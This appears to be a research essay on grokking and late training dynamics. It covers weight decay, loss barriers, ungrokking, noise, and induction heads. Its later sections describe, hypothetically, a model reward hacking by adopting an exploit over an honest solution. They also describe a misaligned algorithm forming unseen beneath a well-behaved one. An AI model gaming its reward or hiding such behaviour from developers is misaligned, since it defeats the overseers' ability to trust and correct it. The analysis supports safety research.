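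With weight decay, the model quickly finds weights that add up to 3, then moves directly towards (1, 1, 1), which has the smallest norm of all such weights and where the model can add any three numbers. It succeeds because the intended rule also has the smallest weights. If the right answer had been three times the first number, the training example would have been the same, and weight decay would have moved the model from the right weights, (3, 0, 0), to the wrong ones.

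Functional distance measures how differently two networks behave. A simple version is the share of inputs on which they give different answers. The modular addition task that Nanda and colleagues used has about 3,830 training sums and 8,940 unseen ones. A network that has memorized the training sums and one that has learned the rule agree on all the training sums, but the memorizing network gets only about one in 113 unseen sums right, by luck. The functional distance between them therefore depends on which inputs are compared. It is 0 on the training sums, 0.99 on the unseen sums and 0.69 on the whole table.

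*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fisher information metric, which lies between the two kinds of distance. It measures a change in the weights by how much the change alters the network's output probabilities. By a measure of this kind, sliding from (1, 4) to (2, 2) along the curve $w_1 w_2 = 4$ has length zero. The length also depends on the inputs, so the move from (3, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) has length zero when measured on the single training example.

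### Lines and curves of low loss

Researchers can also ask whether it is possible to get from one network to another without passing through networks that do the task badly. The usual test blends the two sets of weights in varying proportions and records the worst result. *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier between networks $A$ and $B$ as

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big((1-\lambda) w_A + \lambda w_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(w_A) + L(w_B)\big)$$

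A barrier near zero means that every blend does about as well as the originals.

The small examples show why a loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions is an imperfect guide to their similarity. The weights (1, 4) and (2, 2) compute the same function, but their midpoint, (1.5, 3), multiplies a positive input by 4.5 instead of 4. The straight line between them therefore has a barrier, although the curve $w_1 w_2 = 4$ joins them with no loss. Every blend of (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) fits the training example perfectly, yet the two networks behave differently on other inputs. The order of the units also matters. *BUMP* cites a 2023 result by Ainsworth and colleagues, who removed the barrier between separately trained networks by rearranging the units of one to match the other.

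In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found curves connecting networks that had separately grokked addition modulo 97. Along these curves, the loss never rose above 0.0015 and accuracy never fell below 99.85 per cent. They repeated this ten times, and conjecture that all such solutions belong to one connected region. In their account, grokking is a move within the region of low training loss to the part where held-out loss is also low. If that is right, the network need not pass through high training loss on the way.

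Their other experiment shows that a low-loss solution need not generalize. They divided the addition table in half so that $a+b$ and $b+a$ were always on the same side, and kept the network, its settings and the amount of training data the same as in an ordinary run. The network fitted the training half but did not generalize in any of ten runs. In a random split, about half of the held-out sums have their mirror image in the training data, but none did in this split. Delayed generalization gradually returned as the researchers reduced the share of pairs they kept together towards 70 per cent.

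A network that has learned addition gets every sum in the table right, so it also fits this training half. Solutions that generalize therefore still existed at low training loss, but training did not reach them. A connected region shows where a network could move without getting worse, and training may reach only a small part of it.

Lin and Wang used barriers to find out when in training a network's final solution is settled. They briefly changed the weight decay in copies of a run, then compared each copy with the original at the point where it first reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen data. A barrier often separated the original from copies disturbed early in the wait before generalization. For copies disturbed later, the barrier fell towards zero on all three tasks they tried. In these networks, which generalizing solution a run would reach was largely determined before it had any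 success on unseen data. These barriers lie between two generalizing networks, so they do not measure how far either had moved from its memorizing solution.

### Differences of method

Two networks can give the same answers using different calculations. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) describes memorizing solutions as using units that serve particular training examples, and generalizing solutions as using features that many examples share. By that standard, a network changes its method when it groks. Smaller differences are harder to classify. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained all added using waves, but with different frequencies, so whether they share a method depends on how much detail we describe it in.

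Manning-Coe and colleagues compared grokked networks with networks that had learned steadily, with no long delay, whereas most studies compare a grokked network with its own earlier checkpoints. They kept the data, architecture and regularization the same, and changed only the size of the starting weights to make a network grok or learn steadily. One task was addition modulo 113. The other used the Ising model, a simple physical model of a magnet, and required the network to classify 16-by-16 grids of up and down arrows as being in an ordered or a disordered phase.

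On both tasks, the two kinds of training led to the same features. In the magnet task, the units in the last layer tracked the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring arrows disagree. In the addition task, each unit responded mainly to a single frequency. On a measure of how sharply the units concentrated on particular waves, the grokked networks averaged 0.43 and the steady ones 0.53. A unit that uses the sine and cosine of one frequency equally would score 0.5.

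The networks did not always store these features equally efficiently. The researchers deleted a growing share of the smallest weights and recorded how accuracy fell. If $a$ is the average accuracy over all shares from none to all of the weights, the compressibility score is

$$c = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

An average accuracy of 0.5 gives a score of 2, and 0.95 gives 20. For addition, steady training from small starting weights produced much more compressible networks than grokking did. In the most extreme case, removing 95 per cent of the weights reduced accuracy by only 5 per cent. The reported compression was 25 times that of the base model and five times that of grokking.

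This advantage disappeared with batches of 200 examples instead of 64, and nothing similar appeared in the magnet task. The most compressible networks were also close to failing. Their wave patterns had begun to break down, and with 30 per cent more weight decay, networks learned nothing. So the same features can take more or less efficient forms, but steady training does not reliably produce the more efficient one.

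The agreement on features matters more for the dispute over how far training travels. A grokked network is far from its own memorizing checkpoint, but in these tasks it is not far from what a better-tuned run finds without memorizing first. A long delay followed by a sudden change is therefore not a sign that training has reached a solution ordinary training would miss.

Internal measures can also change long before the answers do. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, measured how many directions a network's internal activity uses:

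$$n = \frac{(\mu_1 + \mu_2 + \cdots + \mu_d)^2}{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \cdots + \mu_d^2}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the variance of the activity along direction $i$, and $d$ is the number of directions. Ten equal variances give 10, while one variance of 10 and nine of 1 give about 3.3. In the deepest layer of networks learning modular addition, this number fell to half its starting value after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the networks generalized only after 250,000 to 500,000. Kazanskii also describes a sharp collapse near generalization, so how early the change appears depends on the threshold. A penalty that forced the activity into fewer directions cut the average time to generalization from about 362,000 steps to about 7,000 at the best settings, which suggests that the compression helps cause generalization.

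### The shape of the training path

The most detailed recent studies of the training path itself are by Yongzhong Xu. For *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, and the models grokked on four of them. Xu saved the weights of the attention layers every 100 steps, subtracted the starting weights, and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the resulting points varied most. In the runs that grokked, this direction accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variance. An earlier paper, *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), had reported that training paths on modular arithmetic quickly settle into three or four dimensions.

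A perfectly straight path would have 100 per cent of its variance along one direction, but a path of equal steps in random directions, in a space with this many dimensions, would still have about 61 per cent ($6/\pi^2$). This is because a random path rarely turns back on itself in such a space, so it looks stretched out. Xu's percentages were 5 to 20 standard deviations above those of random walks, so the difference is real, though modest. Runs without weight decay also had fairly high percentages, so a concentrated path is not unique to grokking.

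Variance also mostly reflects large movements, but small movements may be essential. Xu tested this by weakening the part of each gradient that pointed outside the 16 main directions, starting at step 500. Removing three quarters of it delayed generalization by 600 to 800 steps. Removing all of it prevented generalization in all 12 runs, as did confining the network to 16 random directions. Xu's description of the change in the weights as "essentially one-dimensional" is fair for the variance, but the networks needed directions outside the main 16 to learn the rule.

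Xu also measured the curvature of the loss around the path. A program updates the weights on one batch of examples and then another, and repeats the two updates in reverse order from the same starting weights. The measure is the gap between the two end points, scaled by the size of the steps. It would be zero if the slopes of the loss were the same everywhere. In all 12 runs that grokked at the standard learning rate, the measure began to climb 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent.

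Xu interprets this as a network held in a narrow channel whose walls grow steeper until it escapes into the generalizing solution. The evidence for an escape is weak. The measure also rose 30-fold to 50-fold on the two operations that never generalized, compared with at least 500-fold on those that did. Xu also found that the curvature lies almost entirely at right angles to the main path. As Xu partly acknowledges, this is nearly guaranteed, because in 290,000 dimensions almost any vector is nearly at right angles to a couple of dozen chosen ones. Steep walls beside a channel also don't block movement along it. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the training loss fell steadily from memorization to generalization, so the network had no barrier to cross.

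Pushing the weights in the directions that the order test picked out did not make any of 27 arithmetic runs generalize sooner. In a later paper, Xu found that similar pushes sped up generalization by about 32 per cent when the task was translating commands into actions, and by about 50 per cent when it was tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The shape of the path seems to depend on the task, since the path spread into more directions before generalization on the bracket task but only afterwards on the command task.

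Manning-Coe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the Fisher metric. In the magnet task, successive steps before generalization were almost parallel and pointed towards zero, as they would if weight decay were shrinking all the weights by the same proportion, and the network's representation of the energy did not improve. In modular addition, the path pointed much less directly towards zero, and the wave patterns kept getting sharper until the network generalized.

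### Basins and algorithms

The forum post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* argues against the common picture of grokking as a journey between valleys, or basins, in the loss landscape. In that picture, the network falls into a basin for memorization, wanders about the bottom, and eventually finds a way into the basin for the rule. The post draws on work by Nanda and colleagues, in which the network developed the parts of the rule while the memorized table still determined its answers. On this account, the visible basin reflects whichever algorithm currently matters most to the output, and the network can be building another algorithm as it descends.

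In a toy model, a network's output is $10u + v$ and the target is 1, where $u$ stands for a table that is quick to build and $v$ for a rule that is slow to build. If both start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error raises $u$ ten times as fast as $v$. When the error reaches zero, the table supplies 99 per cent of the answer and the rule 1 per cent. The loss falls smoothly throughout, so someone watching it would have no reason to suspect a second algorithm.

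The post therefore warns that giving well-behaved algorithms wide basins might not be enough to make training fall into one and stay there. If a misaligned algorithm could achieve a lower loss, the network might build it up slowly while the well-behaved one still produced nearly all the output, and developers inspecting the network might mistake the early signs for noise.

One critic replied that a basin, properly defined, contains only networks with the same algorithm and the same internal representations. By that definition, every new piece of circuitry puts the network in a new basin, so it passes through dozens of them before it groks and is never in two at once. This seems to be mostly a disagreement about the word "basin". In the everyday sense of the word, a network's basin does not determine which algorithm it will end up with. Neither definition gives a reason to expect a network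 to keep its first method because it is in that method's basin.

Other commenters described experiments in which networks that work in different ways could often be joined by a curve of low loss but not by a straight line, even after researchers reordered the units. A straight low-loss line may therefore be some evidence that two networks share a method, while a curve is much weaker evidence. One commenter also found a gap in the proof that networks with different methods can always be joined, but concluded that another theorem fills it if one layer has at least two units per training example. Language models are far smaller than that relative to their data.

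The post's claim that the rule starts forming at about the start of training is too strong as a general account. Nanda and colleagues saw clear signs of the rule only after memorization, from about epoch 1,400. On the checkerboard and magnet tasks, researchers found almost no sign of it until shortly before the network generalized. The post leaves open whether the argument extends to language models, which have far fewer weights relative to their training data.

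### Which meanings of "nearby" grokking contradicts

When networks grokked modular arithmetic, their final weights were at least 72 per cent of the starting norm away from their starting values. Gradient descent therefore did not find a nearby solution, if "nearby" means that the weights stay close to where they started. This is little reason for anyone to change their view, because much of that distance came from losing random noise.

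If the claim that gradient descent doesn't travel far means that a finished network behaves like an earlier checkpoint on new inputs, grokking strongly contradicts it. Checkpoints from before and after the transition give the same answers on the training data but different answers on nearly all other inputs. The claim that a network keeps its first method is also false, at least for modular addition, where researchers have identified the later method in detail.

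Grokking is consistent with the claim that training follows a path on which its objective keeps improving, and with the more modest claim that late training ends where a well-tuned run would have ended anyway. The comparison with steady training supports the second claim for two small tasks, but neither task had a useful exploit for the network to find.

To test which of these claims hold for larger models, researchers would need to apply several measures to the same runs. They could compare a checkpoint that seems finished, the final model from that run, and a second final model trained from a different random start. The difference between the two final models would be the baseline for judging what counts as far. For each pair, researchers would measure the distance between the weights after matching equivalent units, the loss barrier, how often the answers differ on inputs chosen in advance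 from outside the training data, and the effect of disabling the same internal component in both.

If the checkpoint differed less from its final model, in both answers and method, than the two final models differed from each other, training would have stayed nearby in the sense that matters to developers, however far the weights had moved. If the weights were close but the answers were not, a small movement in the weights would be no reason for reassurance. Testers would still need to choose inputs carefully, because a model might use an exploit on only one prompt in ten thousand. Its functional distance from a harmless model would then be 0.0001, which looks negligible unless the test includes prompts that trigger the exploit.

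## What moves a network after it has fitted its training data

How far training carries a network after it has fitted its training data depends on what keeps moving the weights. With weight decay, each step changes them by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\lambda w - \eta\nabla L(w) + \xi$$

Weight decay contributes $-\eta\lambda w$, which shrinks every weight by the same proportion. The training loss contributes $-\eta\nabla L(w)$, which is small by this stage but not zero, because more confident predictions can still lower the loss. The term $\xi$ is noise, mostly from training on a random batch of examples at each step. Rounding errors can matter too.

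Researchers disagree about what causes grokking. The cause matters for exploits because weight decay favours solutions with small weights, while the training objective favours solutions that score higher.

### Weight decay and efficient circuits

In the 2022 paper "Omnigrok", Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark proposed that networks generalize when their weight norm lies in a moderate range, the "Goldilocks zone". A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data outside this zone, and it generalizes only after weight decay shrinks its weights into the zone. This explains why researchers can produce grokking on handwritten digits by starting with unusually large weights, but not why networks with small weights should follow the right rule.

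In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that once several circuits can answer the training questions, weight decay favours the most efficient. By their definition, a circuit is efficient if it gives the right answer a much higher score than the wrong ones while using small weights. Rohin Shah, one of the two lead authors, had earlier guessed that networks drift more or less at random until they reach the rule.

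Suppose a memorized table uses 3 units of squared weight norm for each unit of lead, and the rule uses 1. A network that gets a lead of 10 entirely from the table has a squared norm of 30. If the table and the rule each supply half the lead, using separate weights, the squared norm is 20. If the rule supplies all of it, the squared norm is 10. The lead is 10 in all three cases, so the training loss stays the same while the penalty for large weights falls.

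The network memorizes first because a lookup table is quicker to learn than the general rule. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits, one for the table and one for the rule, in which training adjusted only the strength of each. Grokking appeared when the rule was both more efficient and slower to learn than the table. The test loss never fell when they made the rule less efficient, and generalization was not delayed when the network learned both circuits at the same speed.

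In experiments on real transformers, networks trained on random answers, which can only be memorized, needed larger weights to reach the same score as the amount of data grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the rule did not. The measurements varied a good deal between runs, and a few memorizing networks reached the same score with smaller weights than the networks using the rule.

### Losing the rule again

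If efficiency determines which circuit prevails, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when memorizing becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they call ungrokking, and then tested for it. They trained networks on every sum modulo 113 until they learned the rule, then continued training them on only some of those sums.

When the remaining training set was large enough, the networks kept the rule. Below a critical size, their accuracy on the other sums dropped sharply to near zero. The researchers had only removed training examples, and none of the examples contradicted the rule. Networks trained with different strengths of weight decay lost the rule at almost exactly the same training set size. The theory predicts this because the strength of weight decay does not affect which circuit is more efficient.

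Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. In 200 runs, each trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, at least six networks finished with middling test accuracy, such as 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy, some for millions of epochs, before generalizing fully.

These predictions are the strongest evidence for the efficiency account, because Varma and colleagues made them before anyone had reported the effects. Ungrokking also shows that late training has no built-in preference for the true rule, since the network moved towards whichever was more efficient, the rule or the memorised table.

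Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on weight decay, but networks have grokked without it. They accept that the explanation is therefore incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay.

### How long the delay should last

If the gradient of the training loss were exactly zero, each step would multiply the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $t$ steps the weight norm would be

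$$\lVert w_t \rVert = (1-\eta\lambda)^t \, \lVert w_0 \rVert \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t} \, \lVert w_0 \rVert$$

so the time needed to shrink to a fraction $r$ of the original norm would be

$$t = \frac{\ln(1/r)}{\eta\lambda}$$

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) measured how much networks' weights shrink while learning modular arithmetic. In 14 runs, the weight norm at generalization was a median of 0.42 times its value when the network first fitted its training data. With learning rate $\eta = 0.001$ and weight decay $\lambda = 1$, weight decay alone would take $0.868/0.001$, or about 870 steps, to shrink the weights that much.

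Nanda and colleagues used the same learning rate and weight decay, and circuit formation in their main run took about 8,000 steps. Over that time, weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights to $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03 per cent, of their size. A network with weights that small could not have kept assigning high probability to the correct training answers, so the gradient of the training loss must have offset nearly all the decay. As the weights shrink, the margin between right and wrong answers narrows, the training loss rises, and its gradient grows until it balances the decay. After that, the weights can shrink only as fast as the network finds ways to give the same answers with smaller weights.

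Several researchers have nevertheless tried to predict the delay from the shrinking of the weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, proposed that

$$T_{\text{delay}} \propto \frac{1}{\gamma} \, \ln \frac{\lVert w_{\text{mem}} \rVert^2}{\lVert w_{\text{post}} \rVert^2}$$

where $w_{\text{mem}}$ is the weights when the network has just fitted its training data, $w_{\text{post}}$ is the weights after it generalizes, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the weights shrink. They trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.001, using ten runs for each strength of weight decay:

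| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Mean step of generalization | Squared norm after fitting | Squared norm after generalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | none | 14,686 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 | none | none | none |

In the middle of the range, stronger weight decay makes the network generalize sooner, although a tenfold increase from 0.1 to 1 makes it only six times faster. At 2 and above, weight decay is strong enough to interfere with fitting the training data. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures at 0.01 to the absence of a gap between the two norms. But their law implies a delay of roughly 100,000 steps or more at that setting, and they stopped these runs at 15,000.

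They also report that the squared norm shrank by about 0.14 per cent per step. They compare this with the 0.1 per cent by which weight decay shrinks each weight, and conclude that their optimizer amplified the decay. But shrinking every weight by 0.1 per cent shrinks the squared norm by about 0.2 per cent. The weights were therefore shrinking more slowly than they would have under weight decay alone, which again suggests that the training loss was opposing the decay.

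The law is still of some practical use. It predicted the length of the delay with an average error of about 35 per cent over 60 runs, using measurements taken when the network had just fitted its training data.

Kataria's larger survey fits free decay less well. Under free decay, doubling either the weight decay or the learning rate would halve the delay. Across 297 runs that generalized, doubling the weight decay shortened the time to generalization by about 36 per cent, and doubling the learning rate shortened it by about 29 per cent. Doubling the share of the table used for training shortened it by about three quarters. Kataria counted from the start of training, so these times include memorization.

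The optimizer matters too. Most of these experiments use AdamW, which divides the gradient for each weight by its recent typical size, so even a small gradient can produce a sizeable step. When Truong and colleagues used plain gradient descent with the same settings, weight decay drove the weights almost to zero before the network had learned anything.

### Controls that hold the norm fixed

Weights often shrink when a network groks, but that does not show that the shrinking causes grokking. The Omnigrok experiments included networks held at a fixed norm, yet *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described the causal relationship as unclear. One could test it by letting a network memorize as usual and then stopping its weights from shrinking.

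Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small networks on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the networks generalized when their weight norm had fallen to about 54.6, with little variation between runs. The researchers then held the norm at a chosen level by rescaling the weights after every step, starting once the network had memorized its training data.

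The networks generalized at every norm the group tried. The median time was 1,492 steps with the norm held at 0.85 times its natural value, 4,077 at the natural value, 13,426 at 1.15 times, and about 27,900 at 1.3 times, where a few runs had still not generalized when they ended at 30,000 steps. Over most of this range, raising the norm by a tenth of its natural value roughly doubled the time. The group had earlier reported that a high norm prevented grokking, because it had stopped its earlier runs at 20,000 steps.

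This result counts against the idea that a network must enter a particular zone to generalize. Weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, and the rescaling enlarges them all by the same proportion, so the two almost exactly cancelled. The remaining gradient of the training loss must therefore have caused most of the networks' movement. At a fixed norm, a network can reduce its training loss only by increasing the correct answer's lead over the others with weights of the same total size, which is what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. A larger norm probably slowed this down because the training loss was already closer to zero, leaving less to gain by reducing it.

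The size of the weights matters less in networks with layer normalization, which rescales internal activity to a standard size. Weights that come before the rescaling can grow or shrink with little effect on what the network computes. In a small attention network with layer normalization, holding the norm of one group of weights above its usual value delayed generalization by at most a factor of two. Removing the normalization restored the strong dependence on the norm. Large language models generally use some form of normalization, so a law based on the total weight norm is unlikely to carry over to them unchanged.

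In a related experiment, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*) kept the weight norm on its normal course but prevented the network's internal activity from concentrating in a few directions. Of 30 networks, 28 still generalized, but about 8,300 steps later than usual. A normal decline in the norm was therefore not enough for the networks to generalize on time.

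The researchers conclude that the concentration of activity is the main driver. That is less certain, because their intervention may have directly damaged the rule while it was forming, and activity also concentrated in simpler networks that never grokked.

### Grokking without weight decay

If reducing the training loss can lead a network to learn the rule when the weight norm is fixed, weight decay may be unnecessary. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and the weight norm rose during training. In one of their examples, a two-layer network learned addition modulo 23 from 90 per cent of the addition table.

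One explanation for the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing is a late change in the network's features. Training is lazy at first, meaning the network fits its data with the features it started with. If those features suit the task badly, what it learns doesn't carry over to new examples. The remaining training error continues to move the weights, and eventually the features themselves change.

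To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. The weights then need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to change the output by a given amount, so with $\alpha = 100$ a network can fit its data while its features hardly change. Larger values of $\alpha$ lengthened the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, and smaller values shortened it. In a copy of the transformer Nanda and colleagues had studied, the delay almost vanished at $\alpha = 0.15$.

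On this account, large starting weights lead to grokking because they make training lazy, and the Goldilocks zone is a side effect. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two ideas mathematically. Training first moves quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly among solutions that fit the data until it reaches the rich one. Weight decay may start or speed up this drift, but it need not be the only cause.

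The evidence is more doubtful for transformers. With squared error and plain gradient descent, multiplying the output by $\alpha$ makes the gradient about $\alpha^2$ times as large, so experimenters divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep the steps comparable. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, point out that this correction fails for AdamW, whose steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient. With $\alpha = 10$, the correction makes the learning rate a hundred times smaller and weight decay per step a hundred times weaker. Either change alone would delay grokking.

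When Singh and colleagues applied the correction, larger values of $\alpha$ slowed grokking, as the theory predicts. When they kept the learning rate fixed, smaller values slowed it instead. The features of their transformers changed throughout training, which agrees with what Chou and colleagues found using the critical dimension. A sharp switch from lazy to rich training therefore describes the simple networks better than the transformers.

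### Confidence and rounding errors

Without weight decay, only the remaining gradient of the training loss moves the network, and most of that gradient can be useless. A network turns its scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If there are two possible answers and the right one scores higher by 2, its probability is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.127. Doubling both scores widens the gap to 4, which raises the probability to 98 per cent and cuts the loss by more than four fifths, to 0.018, although the network has learned nothing new about the problem.

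Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that this kind of scaling dominates training once a network has fitted its data. The scores grow until the computer's arithmetic fails. Standard 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, so when the right answer's score leads by about 17, adding the wrong answer's contribution no longer changes the total. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and the gradient for the right answer becomes zero too.

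In a network learning addition modulo 113 without weight decay, accuracy on unseen sums stopped improving when rounding errors began in the softmax. Higher-precision arithmetic delayed the errors and allowed more improvement. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores. With this change, networks that had been stuck at chance grokked without regularization, even though their weights grew substantially.

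One training method removes the part of each gradient that merely scales up the network's output scores. Networks trained this way generalized quickly, without the usual long delay, so the rest of the gradient was already leading towards the general rule. This suggests that weight decay also helps by keeping the weights small, which prevents the network from reducing its loss just by becoming more confident. The rest of the gradient may then continue to move the network towards the rule.

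These findings may help explain why Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization. In experiments like theirs, rounding errors may end training before the network learns the rule, so the rule may not need weight decay to form. The delay also depends on how easily the network can memorize. When Prieto and colleagues represented each number with a random code of only 14 binary digits, instead of giving each number its own input, the networks learned modular addition with no delay.

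### Noise and sudden instability

Another account explains late generalization by random drift, without a preference for small weights or a useful gradient. In a large network, the weight settings with zero training loss may form a connected surface. Training quickly reaches some point on it, and noise then moves the network along the surface. Most of the surface consists of memorizing solutions, but if the network drifts for long enough, it will reach a region that generalizes.

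Proponents of the noise explanation argue that, once a network fits its training data, noise on average moves it toward flat regions and keeps it there. Random steps cause larger corrections where the loss rises steeply around the network, so it tends to leave steep regions and stay in flat ones. Flat regions are also much larger, so a random walk spends most of its time in them. If flat solutions generalize better, this drift would produce grokking.

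Noise from random batches may contribute in some settings, but it cannot be the general explanation. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, which removes that noise, and their network still formed the rule gradually and grokked. Ungrokking is a weaker objection, because removing examples increases the number of memorizing solutions, which could make a random walk more likely to end among them.

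The optimizer can also move a network abruptly. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) described how, very late in training with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, stable and unstable periods alternate, and the norm of the last layer's weights rises and levels off in cycles. They call these episodes slingshots. Without explicit regularization, the arithmetic networks they studied grokked almost only when a slingshot began.

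Grokking does not require slingshots either. Kumar and colleagues obtained it with plain gradient descent, which has no adaptive steps, and Varma and colleagues saw no slingshots in most of their experiments. But slingshots show that late changes can come from the training software as well as from the objective. Changing the optimizer or the precision of the arithmetic may affect whether a late transition happens.

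### When these forces would lead to an exploit

No single force is necessary for grokking. Weight decay, the remaining training loss and instability can each contribute, and their importance depends on the network and the training settings. For exploits, it is more useful to distinguish solutions that training favours because they need smaller weights from those it favours because they score higher.

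Let $L_H$ and $L_E$ be the training loss of an honest solution and of an exploit, and let $P_H$ and $P_E$ be their squared weight norms. With weight decay of the simple kind, the objective favours the exploit when

$$L_H - L_E > \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(P_E - P_H)$$

If the exploit and the alternative do equally well in training, weight decay favours the exploit only if it needs smaller weights. Weight decay can also favour a solution that does slightly worse in training but needs smaller weights, as it did in the networks that stopped producing their memorized false answers.

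A solution that generalizes can have a larger weight penalty than one that memorizes. Gning and Dohmatob, who proved that grokking does not require weight decay, studied a model with one input that always indicates the right answer and many irrelevant inputs that the model can use to memorize its training data. The informative input has a small amplitude $\varepsilon$, and the model multiplies it by two weights, $u$ and $v$. To rely on this input fully, the model needs $\varepsilon u v = 1$, which makes the weight penalty at least $\lambda/\varepsilon$, or $100\lambda$ when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

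In one experiment, Gning and Dohmatob used 400 examples, 360 irrelevant inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.001$. The model never learned to use the informative input, however long training lasted, because the weight penalty outweighed the improvement in fit. When they made the signal ten times stronger, the model learned to use it at every strength of weight decay they tried. Similarly, a developer's intention may be only weakly reflected in the training data, while a crude substitute is easy to detect. Weight decay would then favour the substitute.

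The objective can favour a higher-scoring exploit even if the exploit increases the weight norm substantially. If the exploit lowers the loss by 0.3 and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the objective favours it as long as it adds less than 60 units to the squared norm. The pressure towards the exploit persists after the model has become good at its task by legitimate means, unless those means score as well as the exploit.

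A small example of reinforcement learning shows how this works. Suppose a model attempts a task honestly or tries an exploit, and the probability of the exploit is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a single weight. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.7, and the exploit earns 1. The average reward is $0.7 + 0.3p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is

$$0.3\,p\,(1-p)$$

The slope is positive whenever $p$ lies between 0 and 1, so training makes the exploit more likely. With a learning rate of 1, $p$ rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent in about 360 steps. Reaching 50 per cent takes about 3,400 steps from 0.1 per cent, and more than three million from one in a million. A model that starts with a rare exploit could therefore look honest for most of a long run and then change quickly, even without weight decay or noise. If $p$ is exactly zero, it stays there, because the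 model never receives the reward. If honest attempts also come to earn 1, the slope becomes zero.

Agents trained by playing against one another have found exploits late in training because their reward continued to favour improvement. The language model that Wang and colleagues trained on one maths problem kept changing after its training accuracy had levelled off, with or without weight decay. Neither case requires the unusual conditions of the arithmetic experiments.

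The difference also affects what developers can see. An exploit that replaces the honest solution only because it is more efficient has to give nearly the same answers in training, so ordinary training scores would not reveal the change. It would show only on inputs where the two solutions differ. An exploit that wins because it scores higher has to appear in the model's training behaviour before the reward can strengthen it. Developers could catch it by examining that behaviour, but the score alone would look like progress.

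The remedies also differ. Reducing weight decay would slow a drift towards a solution that fits the data with smaller weights, although the ungrokking results suggest that it would not change which solution that is. It would not prevent the model from learning an exploit that earns more reward. To prevent that, developers have to correct the reward, or find and penalize the exploit while the model still uses it rarely. Tasks that the model cannot solve honestly need particular care, because even an unreliable exploit earns more on them than an honest attempt.

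## Whether late transitions happen in large language models

It is harder to establish whether the same forces can move a large language model away from its early solutions. Nanda and Lieberum doubted that grokking was relevant to such models, which rarely see the same text twice. But a model could still change its methods late in training without having memorized anything first.

A model can gain a skill, such as continuing a repeated phrase, while its other methods stay the same, or it can replace one method for a task with another. Researchers have good evidence that language models gain skills abruptly, but gaining a skill does not by itself move a model away from what it learned earlier. Even a newly learned exploit changes the model's behaviour only if the model uses it in place of the honest method. The dispute is therefore about whether models replace their methods, and there is less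 evidence for that.

### Induction heads

The best-documented transition in language models is the formation of induction heads, circuits that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked this transition through the training of 34 transformers.

The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a story mentions the name Dursley, which the model reads as three tokens (words or pieces of words): "D", "urs" and "ley". The earlier head records at each token which token came before it, so "urs" is marked as following "D". When "D" appears again, the later head searches for a token that followed "D", finds "urs", and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the circuit follows a general rule rather than a table of common phrases.

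Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text it is reading without any change to its weights, by how much lower its loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The gap was below 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, and about 0.4 from 5 billion onwards. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads also formed and the training loss briefly fell unusually fast.

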